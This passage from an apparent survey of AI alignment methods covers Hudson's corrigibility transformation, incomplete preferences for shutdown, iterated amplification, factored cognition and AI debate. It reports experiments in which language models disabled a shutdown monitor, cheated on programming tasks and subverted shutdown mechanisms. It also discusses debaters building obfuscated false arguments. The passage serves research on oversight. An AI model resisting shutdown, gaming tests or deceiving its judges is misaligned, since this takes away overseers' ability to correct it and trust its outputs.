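*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify almost any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown and other changes to its goal, which Hudson calls updates. The machine doesn't have to care about human wishes. It is first given an option to refuse updates without penalty. Its reward for each action is then the long-run value it would expect under the original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them.

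Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10 and may receive a shutdown order on the way. A detour to a button that blocks such orders costs 1. If the robot goes straight there and accepts orders, it has a 50 percent chance of being shut down. With a bonus of 0.1, the values in this invented example are:

| Action | Original goal | Modified goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse orders | 10 | 10 |
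| Go straight there, accept orders | 5 | 10.1 |
| Take the detour, refuse orders | 9 | 9 |
| Take the detour, accept orders | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, forbidding the robot to refuse a shutdown order would only lead it to take the detour. Its best action under the modified goal is to go straight to the target and accept any order to shut down.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told the models that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they planned to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. This fell to 1 percent when the prompt gave them the modified goal. They still cheated about 92 percent of the time, because the method leaves the original goal unchanged and only makes people better able to correct it.

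The method makes the machine care only about its immediate reward, so its competence depends on how well it predicts long-run value. The method discourages the machine from blocking updates only in ways that require it to give up some immediate reward, and a machine that accepts every correction can still do serious damage before anyone corrects it. Hudson gave the language models the modified goal as an instruction and has not yet tested whether training them on it would work as well.

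### Incomplete preferences

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues start from a result by Thornley. A machine that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. A machine that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

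The proposed solution makes the value of shutting down depend on what the person has ordered. The machine compares its options on obedience to that order first and considers the task only to break ties. Ordinary numbers can't express this priority if the task reward has no upper limit, because a large enough reward would outweigh any fixed penalty for disobeying. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the paper's title allow one value to be infinitely larger than another.

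A rater with incomplete preferences may be unable to rank two answers because one is more accurate and the other is kinder. If the rater has to choose anyway, as is usual in RLHF, they may choose differently on different days. The machine will treat this inconsistency as error, and a machine that models people as error-prone has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the machine learn several utility functions for the same person.

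The drawback is that the machine has more to learn and often has no single best option. Benavoli and colleagues also admit that a preference that changes with the person's instructions is hard to learn from preference data. Thornley has proposed instead that the machine compare only courses of events of equal length, so that it gains nothing by staying on longer. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance and that the machine would treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty.

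Telling a language model to give shutdown priority is not a reliable substitute. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that is supposed to take precedence over the user's requests.

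## Can many small human judgements be combined into one that no human could make?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and assistance games need a model of the human. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is meant to work without one. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the AI answer them, and then combines the answers.

### One person and many copies

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. People's unaided judgement of the designs may be poor, and data on how a transit system turned out arrive ten years late. But a person can ask which design would be more useful, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split further. Cost, for instance, includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person then weighs the answers, for example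 by deciding which risks are worth taking. The hope is that the model learns these value judgements from how the person combines the answers, without anyone having to write them down as a reward function.

Training runs four processes at the same time:

1. The person and several copies of the model answer questions as a team. The person writes a subquestion, the model answers it, and after a fixed number of these the person writes the final answer. The software records everything the person wrote.
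2. A second model, the stand-in, learns from these records to predict what the person would write.
3. The stand-in takes the person's place in the team, which can now answer many more questions without using human time.
4. The main model learns to predict the team's final answer from the question alone.

At first the main model answers at random, so the person can correctly answer only the questions they could have answered alone. The model learns those simple answers. The person can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. Amplification means extending what the team can answer, and distillation means training the model to match the team. The stand-in has to keep learning throughout, because the person is reacting to a model that keeps changing.

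The person doesn't have to read all the material. If the question is about the biggest risks in a hundred-page design document, they can look at small parts of it and keep splitting the question until each smaller question depends on a few isolated facts.

If the model learned to imitate the team perfectly, each copy would answer as the person would with the help of further copies, and each of those would do the same. The ideal limit is a tree of people consulting people, which Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". If everyone in the tree asks three subquestions, the ten levels below the person at the top contain 88,572 people. Training never builds this tree, because the model stands in for everything below the first level. The finished model may learn to treat a problem as a whole instead of following the tree's steps.

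AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used the same loop, as Ord explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search that calls the network thousands of times finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network then learns to predict the results of the search. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program always has an outside check on its progress. IDA has no such check, because only the person's judgement defines a good answer. The loop alone doesn't make a system safe, and Ord points out that laboratories could use it, with longer reasoning as the amplifier, to raise a model's abilities very quickly.

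Christiano and his co-authors preferred IDA to IRL for tasks beyond human scale because IRL would need an accurate model of human thinking, and people's behaviour alone isn't enough to confirm that a model is accurate. IDA gives the person more help instead of calculating what they would have thought. It copies people's decisions without separating their values from their mistakes, so it also copies the mistakes and relies on the rest of the team to outweigh them.

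### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computing problems. In one, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after, for example, 40 rounds. The question can be split in two by asking where the item is after 20 rounds, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The model first learns to answer for two or three rounds, then for more and more. The other tasks were evaluating a chain of variables, adding up a function over many inputs, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the label attached to the part of a network that contains a given point.

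The model trained with IDA learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. But it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question and combine the results (6,000 to 24,000 per task), while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. If an expert had to supply the examples, this difference would determine whether the training was affordable.

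In the experiments, however, a hand-coded program took the expert's place and split every question correctly. The paper states that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when the splits are messy. Each problem also had one exact answer, so combining the parts involved no value judgements. The experiments do show that training can remain stable when the target depends on the model being trained, which was not obvious beforehand.

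The case for real tasks is that a team of copies only has to do better than a single copy. If ten copies together did 10 percent better than one, the model would still have something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics or conflicting careers. Human organisations have these difficulties and still often outperform individuals.

### How errors add up

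A tree of thousands of judgements can go wrong at any one of them. Suppose each step independently fails 1 percent of the time and any failure spoils the final answer. The chance of success after n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 percent for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

Voting helps a great deal if the errors are independent. If three copies answer each step and the majority wins, a step fails only when at least two copies are wrong. The probability of that is

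3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

and the chance of getting 1,000 steps right rises to 74 percent.

But copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the errors are shared, so that every copy gets the same one step in 1,000 wrong, and the rest are independent.

| Steps | One answer per step | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, a tenth of errors shared |
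|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 29% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5% | practically 0 |

Five votes per step would raise the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right to 99 percent if errors were independent. But voting can't correct a step that every copy gets wrong, so with shared errors, no number of votes can raise that chance above 37 percent.

Using different models reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't remove it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compared the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41. A human vote was therefore a more useful check on a model than the other model's vote.

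Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested how far voting can go. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose each move. It saw only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. The system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

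pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives about a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The researchers required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. In theory, the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only a few more votes per step.

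Even here, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. When Meyerson and colleagues included very long or badly formatted answers, they found far more moves where both votes were wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or word fragments) were wrong about one time in ten. The system therefore discarded these answers, which removed some of the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. If most copies tend to make the same mistake, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

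The puzzle tests whether a model can carry out a plan, since the prompt contained the strategy and the rules defined the steps. In IDA, someone has to find the steps. Judgements about a transit system also rarely match word for word, which makes votes harder to count. But a real decision may still be sound despite a few poor estimates, and a person who sees an absurd subanswer can reject it. Assuming that any failure is fatal is therefore too strict for many tasks, though it suits those where one hidden flaw matters, such as a security hole or a false step in a proof.

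### Copies of imperfect copies

Yudkowsky raised a different objection about error in 2018, in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which intersperses his objections with Christiano's replies. He found particular promise in the proposal's idea that an exact imitation of a good person would be just as trustworthy as that person. But training produces only approximate imitations, and the next round of IDA approximates a team of those approximations. He asked how quickly trustworthiness would decline through these steps.

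Yudkowsky thinks that whether an imperfect copy of Christiano is safe depends on the kind of flaw. A copy that behaved just like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. A copy that only had to seem human to a human judge could have any harmful property the judge can't detect. Yudkowsky compares the judge's task to checking a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can test whether the program solves them, but it is much harder to establish that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

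Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said he was not relying on it. He wanted to add two safeguards. The first was "informed oversight", in which a more capable overseer sees enough of a model's reasoning to recognise when an action has a harmful side effect. In IDA, the amplified team would be this overseer. The second was a set of techniques for finding situations in which a model might behave very badly, or for proving that there are none. With both safeguards, an imperfect copy might make many mistakes but would not be working towards a harmful goal. Christiano acknowledged that IDA's safety depended on solving these other hard problems, and said that if either safeguard proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

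Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could build the imitator safely. To imitate someone well, a system needs the ability to imitate as well as every ability that person displays. People are far cleverer than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person through a day's thinking would therefore already be powerful, and developers would have to trust it before IDA had given them any reason to. One possible remedy was to train a million different predictors and test them against real people wherever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each a day of someone's thinking. Christiano thought a clever method would need far fewer, but he had already become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors. He accepted that a millionfold slowdown would rule the method out and thought even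 a tenfold one almost certainly would, since less careful developers would get ahead.

The other main objection is that safe parts don't necessarily make a safe whole. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so that the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. Yudkowsky adds that this person couldn't use the room to order the food they like. In the same way, if thousands of kind people each process one slip of paper and nobody understands the overall plan, their kindness has no influence on the plan. He calls this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

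Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of good parts must itself be good. In his view, a system becomes dangerous when something in it searches hard for ways to achieve a bad goal. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. He agreed that a team of well-meaning agents could still set up a dangerous search, and that this would put researchers "back to square one".

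Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but thought that rival approaches to alignment would face most of them too. Yudkowsky considered the proposal unworkable unless an aligned superintelligence already existed, yet he urged donors to give Christiano as much money as he could use. They could not settle whether a team can become highly capable by steps that its members understand.

### Can insight be split?

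As a challenge, Yudkowsky asked how any number of workers who each live for one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. Each worker begins the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. He saw no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design. The workers could follow rules that amounted to running a mind that understood it, but then the understanding and the control would belong to that mind.

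Christiano proposed testing this by experiment, though he thought machine learning at the time was far from being able to invent new algorithms. He also accepted that IDA can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers this way, even if each person worked only briefly.

Both positions concern factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small pieces done by workers who each see little of the whole. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested it by asking people to judge arguments one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of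 the argument and did not see the review. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step sound.

Ought's experiment covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments two levels deep, the best accuracy was 69 percent. The method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the cut-off points for this result after seeing the data. When they did the same for people who saw only the claim, accuracy was 55 percent. Two other settings for the two-level arguments gave 59 and 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought describes the method as brittle.

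In two of the method's failures, splitting the text removed the meaning that the judges needed. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The reviewer called them "kids" and "brats" in the supporting quotations. Anyone who read the whole review would learn that they were adults, since one had graduated from college, but the evidence was scattered and no short quotation corrected the impression. Another reviewer conveyed approval of a film by describing a string of small humiliations that the heroine suffers, and no single sentence in the passage praised the film. In most of the cases where the method accepted a false claim, judges also failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing, which is hard to spot without knowing what else should be there.

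A more open-ended experiment in 2018 had volunteers solve programming puzzles in relay, each working for ten minutes before handing over their notes and code. Each puzzle would have taken one person between 20 and 90 minutes. The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. In one chain of 41 people, an error in a single line of code was still there at the end because nobody had time to understand the program well enough to find it. The volunteers had little practice, and there was no comparison group of people working alone.

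*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) presented the film-review study to other alignment researchers. In a later comment on it, Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, said that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no follow-up. The results don't refute factored cognition, because IDA would use far larger trees and workers who had learned to split questions well. But the main human evidence for a central assumption of IDA comes from a few small studies with mixed results.

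### Methods that followed

IDA as published trains a model to imitate the team's answers. Its inventors suspected that in many important applications the team would instead score the model's answers, and the model would learn to earn high scores. Jan Leike and others developed a similar idea in 2018 called recursive reward modelling. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a process in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation helps to train a more capable one. In the transit example, one model might check the cost estimates and another the passenger forecasts, and a person would use both reports to score the whole design. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats recursive reward modelling and IDA as ways to break a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise and recombine. When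 training rewards high scores, the model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring, as in RLHF.

In 2021, Jeff Wu and others at OpenAI applied the approach to summarising books. A model summarises short passages, then summarises the summaries, until one summary covers the whole book. A rater can compare two summaries of a passage without having read the book. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, note that this kind of splitting suits tasks that are easy to divide. A book is only partly divisible, because a remark in the second chapter may matter only because of something in the twentieth, and a model summarising only the earlier passage may leave it out.

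AI critics divide up the checking of an answer rather than the task itself. A critic model points to possible flaws in the answer, and a person decides whether each one is real. This helps most with flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm. In debate, a related method, two models argue opposing sides, so the model that answers a subquestion is also defending a side, whereas in IDA an independent copy answers it.

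AI feedback from written principles saves even more human effort. In Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to a list of principles written by people, and its choices replace those of human raters. This applies one set of human judgements, made in advance, to cases that the people who made them may not have thought of. The original hope for IDA was instead to build a difficult judgement out of many easier human ones.

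Splitting a task can also help people say what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that breaks a large request into a tree of small decisions. Users only choose between options or rank them, and the system applies their preferences to later branches. The design draws on IDA and work on book summarisation, and is meant to let people direct a project they couldn't specify in full.

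### Splitting tasks with current models

Splitting an easy problem into subtasks is often unnecessary. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several ways of using a language model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. When the model wrote a plan and then carried out the subtasks one by one, it solved 92.34 percent of the problems and used about 2,443 tokens on each. When it reasoned step by step in a single answer, it solved 93.17 percent with about 396 tokens each. Splitting therefore used about six times as many tokens without improving accuracy. This is weak evidence about tasks beyond human scale, but it shows that splitting a task can take extra computation even when it goes well.

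Combining small judgements can also go badly wrong. In subtask delegation, a model divides the task, answers the parts it is confident about and leaves the others to a person. This partly reverses IDA, where the person does the dividing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that delegation got every item wrong on three sets of questions about deception. On one of them, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The question was whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but the model split it into questions about the topic of the conversation. People could answer all of those correctly without considering whether the assistant was deceptive. In logic puzzles, the model translated each person's statement into formal notation with complete confidence but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

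The researchers suggested having the model use different instructions for different types of task. A larger test in October 2026, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used a version of delegation in which the model stated the overall objective and explained why each subtask mattered. Committees of three people judged each of 3,957 items. Delegation, with Gemini as the assistant, slightly raised the committees' overall accuracy, but they became much worse at catching the model's mistakes.

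| Committee accuracy | Without help | With subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans by AI agents | 89.7% | 84.9% |

This probably happened because people had few judgements left to make. On one set of questions, about cultural knowledge, the model had already answered 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none open, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change, and the test involved no training of the kind IDA uses. But the lower accuracy on Gemini's errors suggests that any method in which people assemble answers supplied by a model could make those people more accurate on average but less useful as overseers.

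Better use of the unassisted judgements could have raised accuracy. Claude Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent of the items, and always knowing whether to trust Sonnet or the human committee would have raised that to 78.0 percent. But the researchers found no reliable way to tell which to trust. They tested rules for choosing across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

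Yin and colleagues demonstrated one case in which combining partial human judgements works without splitting the task. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still know that the problem isn't the heart. For a multiple-choice question with four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty, the researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask only whether the diagnosis from their own specialty is correct. If the specialist says no, that rules out one option.

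An AI system that gives the right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. One that gives a wrong answer avoids it two times in three, because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. If A is the system's accuracy and q is how often it avoids the ruled-out option, then q = A + ⅔(1 − A), which rearranges to

A = 3q − 2.

A system that avoids the ruled-out option 90 percent of the time is therefore right 70 percent of the time, even if no specialist could have answered the questions alone. At that accuracy, matching the precision of an estimate based on full answers takes almost four times as many of these partial labels. The researchers also used the estimate in place of ordinary accuracy when searching for better AI agent designs, and the resulting agents performed better.

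The specialists must be right about their own fields, and the correct answer must be on the list of possible answers. A transit plan has no list like this, and its flaws may lie in how the parts fit together, which is no specialist's responsibility. The estimate also gives only the share of answers that are right, so a patient who gets one of the diagnoses still can't tell whether it is correct.

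## Is it harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie?

In debate, an AI opponent decides which part of an answer deserves a closer look, whereas in IDA a person decides how to split a hard question. Debate relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as a hypothesis about people and AI systems that only experiments can settle. Theorists have since worked out when it holds and when it fails in simplified models.

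### The game

The two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's Go programs did. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without running the debate.

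Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Switching to Hawaii wouldn't help Alice, because she would be conceding that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

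The full case for Bali is a tree containing every point in its favour, every objection and every reply, and it is far too large for the judge to read. The debate follows only one branch, but Alice chose the one where she thought Bob's answer was weakest, so if the answer survives there, it would probably have survived elsewhere. Similarly, someone who can't evaluate a single move in Go can still learn which of two professionals is better by seeing who wins. If Alice is a weak critic, though, surviving her best objection is little evidence that the answer is good.

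### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example, counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. She must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob points to it, and Alice has to split that half in turn.

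| Step | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 2 | 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 3 | 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 4 | 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 |
| 5 | 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 |
| 6 | 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 |
| 7 | 91 | 1 | 0 | The judge checks 91 |

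Alice has to call 91 a prime, but it is 7 × 13. The judge did six small additions and checked one number. If Alice had hidden the extra prime elsewhere, she would have had to defend a different composite number. If she had said 25, she could have given a true count at every step, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. The debate also stays short for larger ranges, since 30 splits are enough for a billion numbers.

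Bob, however, has to know which half is wrong. He can count the primes up to 100 himself, but for very large ranges even the best known methods take too long to be feasible. If he guessed at random at each of the six splits above, he would reach 91 only one time in 64, and Alice would win otherwise.

### What a limited judge can settle

As with the completed sudoku, a fast judge who checks one helper's answer can settle the problems in NP. Debate adds an opponent. Alice must now find a statement that holds up against every reply Bob could make, and each further round lets the same judge settle problems that appear harder still. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question, then for every problem in the class PSPACE there is a fast judge with whom the best play leads to the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem a computer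 can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long, such as finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

They warn that these results are "analogies only". The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power, and the judge is an algorithm that never makes a mistake. No system people could train would solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge doesn't, in principle, limit what debate can settle.

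*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge doesn't have to read much either. For a calculation that a circuit of about a million logic gates can perform, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob means, one for the output Alice gave it and two for its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. The proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't count their effort.

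### The link with amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. Theorists can define the complexity class PSPACE through games between two opponents, which correspond to debate, or through questions that split into further questions, which correspond to amplification. Both methods use a tree of questions too large for anyone to read. In amplification, the model learns which subquestions to ask by imitating a person. If it learned instead to ask whatever would expose an inconsistency in the answers, the two methods would be nearly the same, except that amplification trains the model with feedback on every step and debate only with feedback on the whole exchange.

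Debate has an advantage when useful subquestions are hard to find. Suppose there are 1,000 possible holidays and the judge can compare any two. A debate can find the best one in two statements, because if Alice names anything else, Bob will name something better, while a tree of pairwise comparisons would need ten levels. But finding the right question is still difficult, and Bob now has to do it instead of the person.

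### Weaknesses its inventors named

Many decisions depend on a large body of evidence, but a debate focuses on one point. Alice could summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary, as he did with the prime counts. Irving and colleagues note that this works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure it gives the right result otherwise.

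Debate also has trouble with processes that involve chance. Alice and Bob can debate a long simulation as they debated the primes. Alice states the situation halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. But if each step is partly random, Alice can choose the outcomes that suit her without making any single step suspicious. She could claim that 100 coin tosses all came up heads, which happens about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and Bob could not show that any particular toss was wrong. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but the inventors doubted that any realistic system could learn to play that version.

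Training may also fail to settle on honesty, even if honesty is the best strategy. Both systems might learn to be honest and then lose the ability to expose lies, because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles.

Finally, the debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same network for both mostly solves this problem. Speaking first or last could still be an advantage, but developers can measure it, and they can have the pair debate each question twice, switching the order the second time.

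### When the truth takes longer to defend

An honest debater can run out of time even against an equally capable opponent. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a model in which the world is a list of features and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge draws correct conclusions from each revealed feature but stops listening after N arguments from each side. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge can make the largest possible error.

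Suppose a bridge is safe only if it passes ten tests, and it has passed all ten. Each debater may reveal five facts. The honest debater reveals five passes, and the dishonest one reveals irrelevant facts, such as the color of the paint. If the judge initially thought each test was equally likely to be a pass or a fail, it now puts the probability that the bridge is safe at (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, because five results are still unknown. The judge in this model ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal, whereas a real judge might wonder why the debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe never named a failed test.

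A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely answer, which the honest debater must use a turn to supply. On some questions, every new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the speaking order changes the result a great deal, the debate is probably far from the truth.

Honest debaters do better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as survey answers from unconnected people. The arguments' effects on the judge's belief then add up, on a suitable scale, and the speaking order makes no difference. Both sides present their strongest evidence, and the judge's remaining error depends on whether the evidence neither side had time to present favours one of them.

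The model leaves out the kind of statement that mattered most in the prime example. "There are 11 primes between 51 and 100" summarises 50 facts and commits Alice to all of them. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are critical to whether debate succeeds.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Dishonest debaters can also hide errors in high-level claims. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions and split their claims into smaller ones. A dishonest debater could often split a claim so that both sides knew the argument contained an error but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

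Factoring is a simple example. Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could repeat the process to find a factor, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

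If Alice splits her claim into q parts and only one is false, an honest Bob who has to guess picks the false part about one time in q. Over three rounds with ten parts each, his chance of picking the false part every time is about 1 in 1,000.

Alice can build such an argument for any false claim F in formal logic. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. She can then split each claim the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which one is false, and she doesn't need to know which.

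The judge can't side with every critic who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say this about an honest argument too. Inspecting individual steps may not reveal the difference, since nearly every step in an obfuscated argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They found no such recognisable pattern in the physics debates, and believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. Honest arguments were also long, and two of them had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

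The problem comes partly from how experts know things. A physicist may be confident that an answer is wrong because of long experience with similar problems. That experience doesn't necessarily help her find the faulty step in an argument quite different from her own reasoning, and she can't easily pass it on to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw when the argument is wrong. Such a search is likely to succeed if the argument is small compared with the computing power available in training, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed that many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind. IDA has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues,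 2025) still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for a case that debate is safe.

### Writing the whole argument out

One remedy, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that. A false conclusion requires a false step, which Bob can find by reading them all. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a rater could oversee the drafting of a long contract by looking at a few sentences.

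A second theorem allows for people who disagree with each other. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. When a step in this version depends on chance, each debater supplies a random number without seeing the other's, and the protocol combines the two so that neither debater can control the result.

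The second theorem requires that small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Suppose that changing every probability by up to a small amount changes the chance of the final answer by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with K². When K is small, the method saves a lot of work. But if an argument has 10,000 uncertain steps and any one of them can ruin it, K can be about 10,000 and K² is 100 million, so it would be less work to have people check every step.

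The larger obstacle is that Alice must write everything down. For software, she would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. An AI system may also know something that no human-readable argument of manageable length could justify. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors leave open whether debate could cover such knowledge without allowing obfuscated arguments again.

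### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the summaries and changes Bob's task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of the one they released in 2025. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states how probable he thinks it is. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that his estimate agrees with her.
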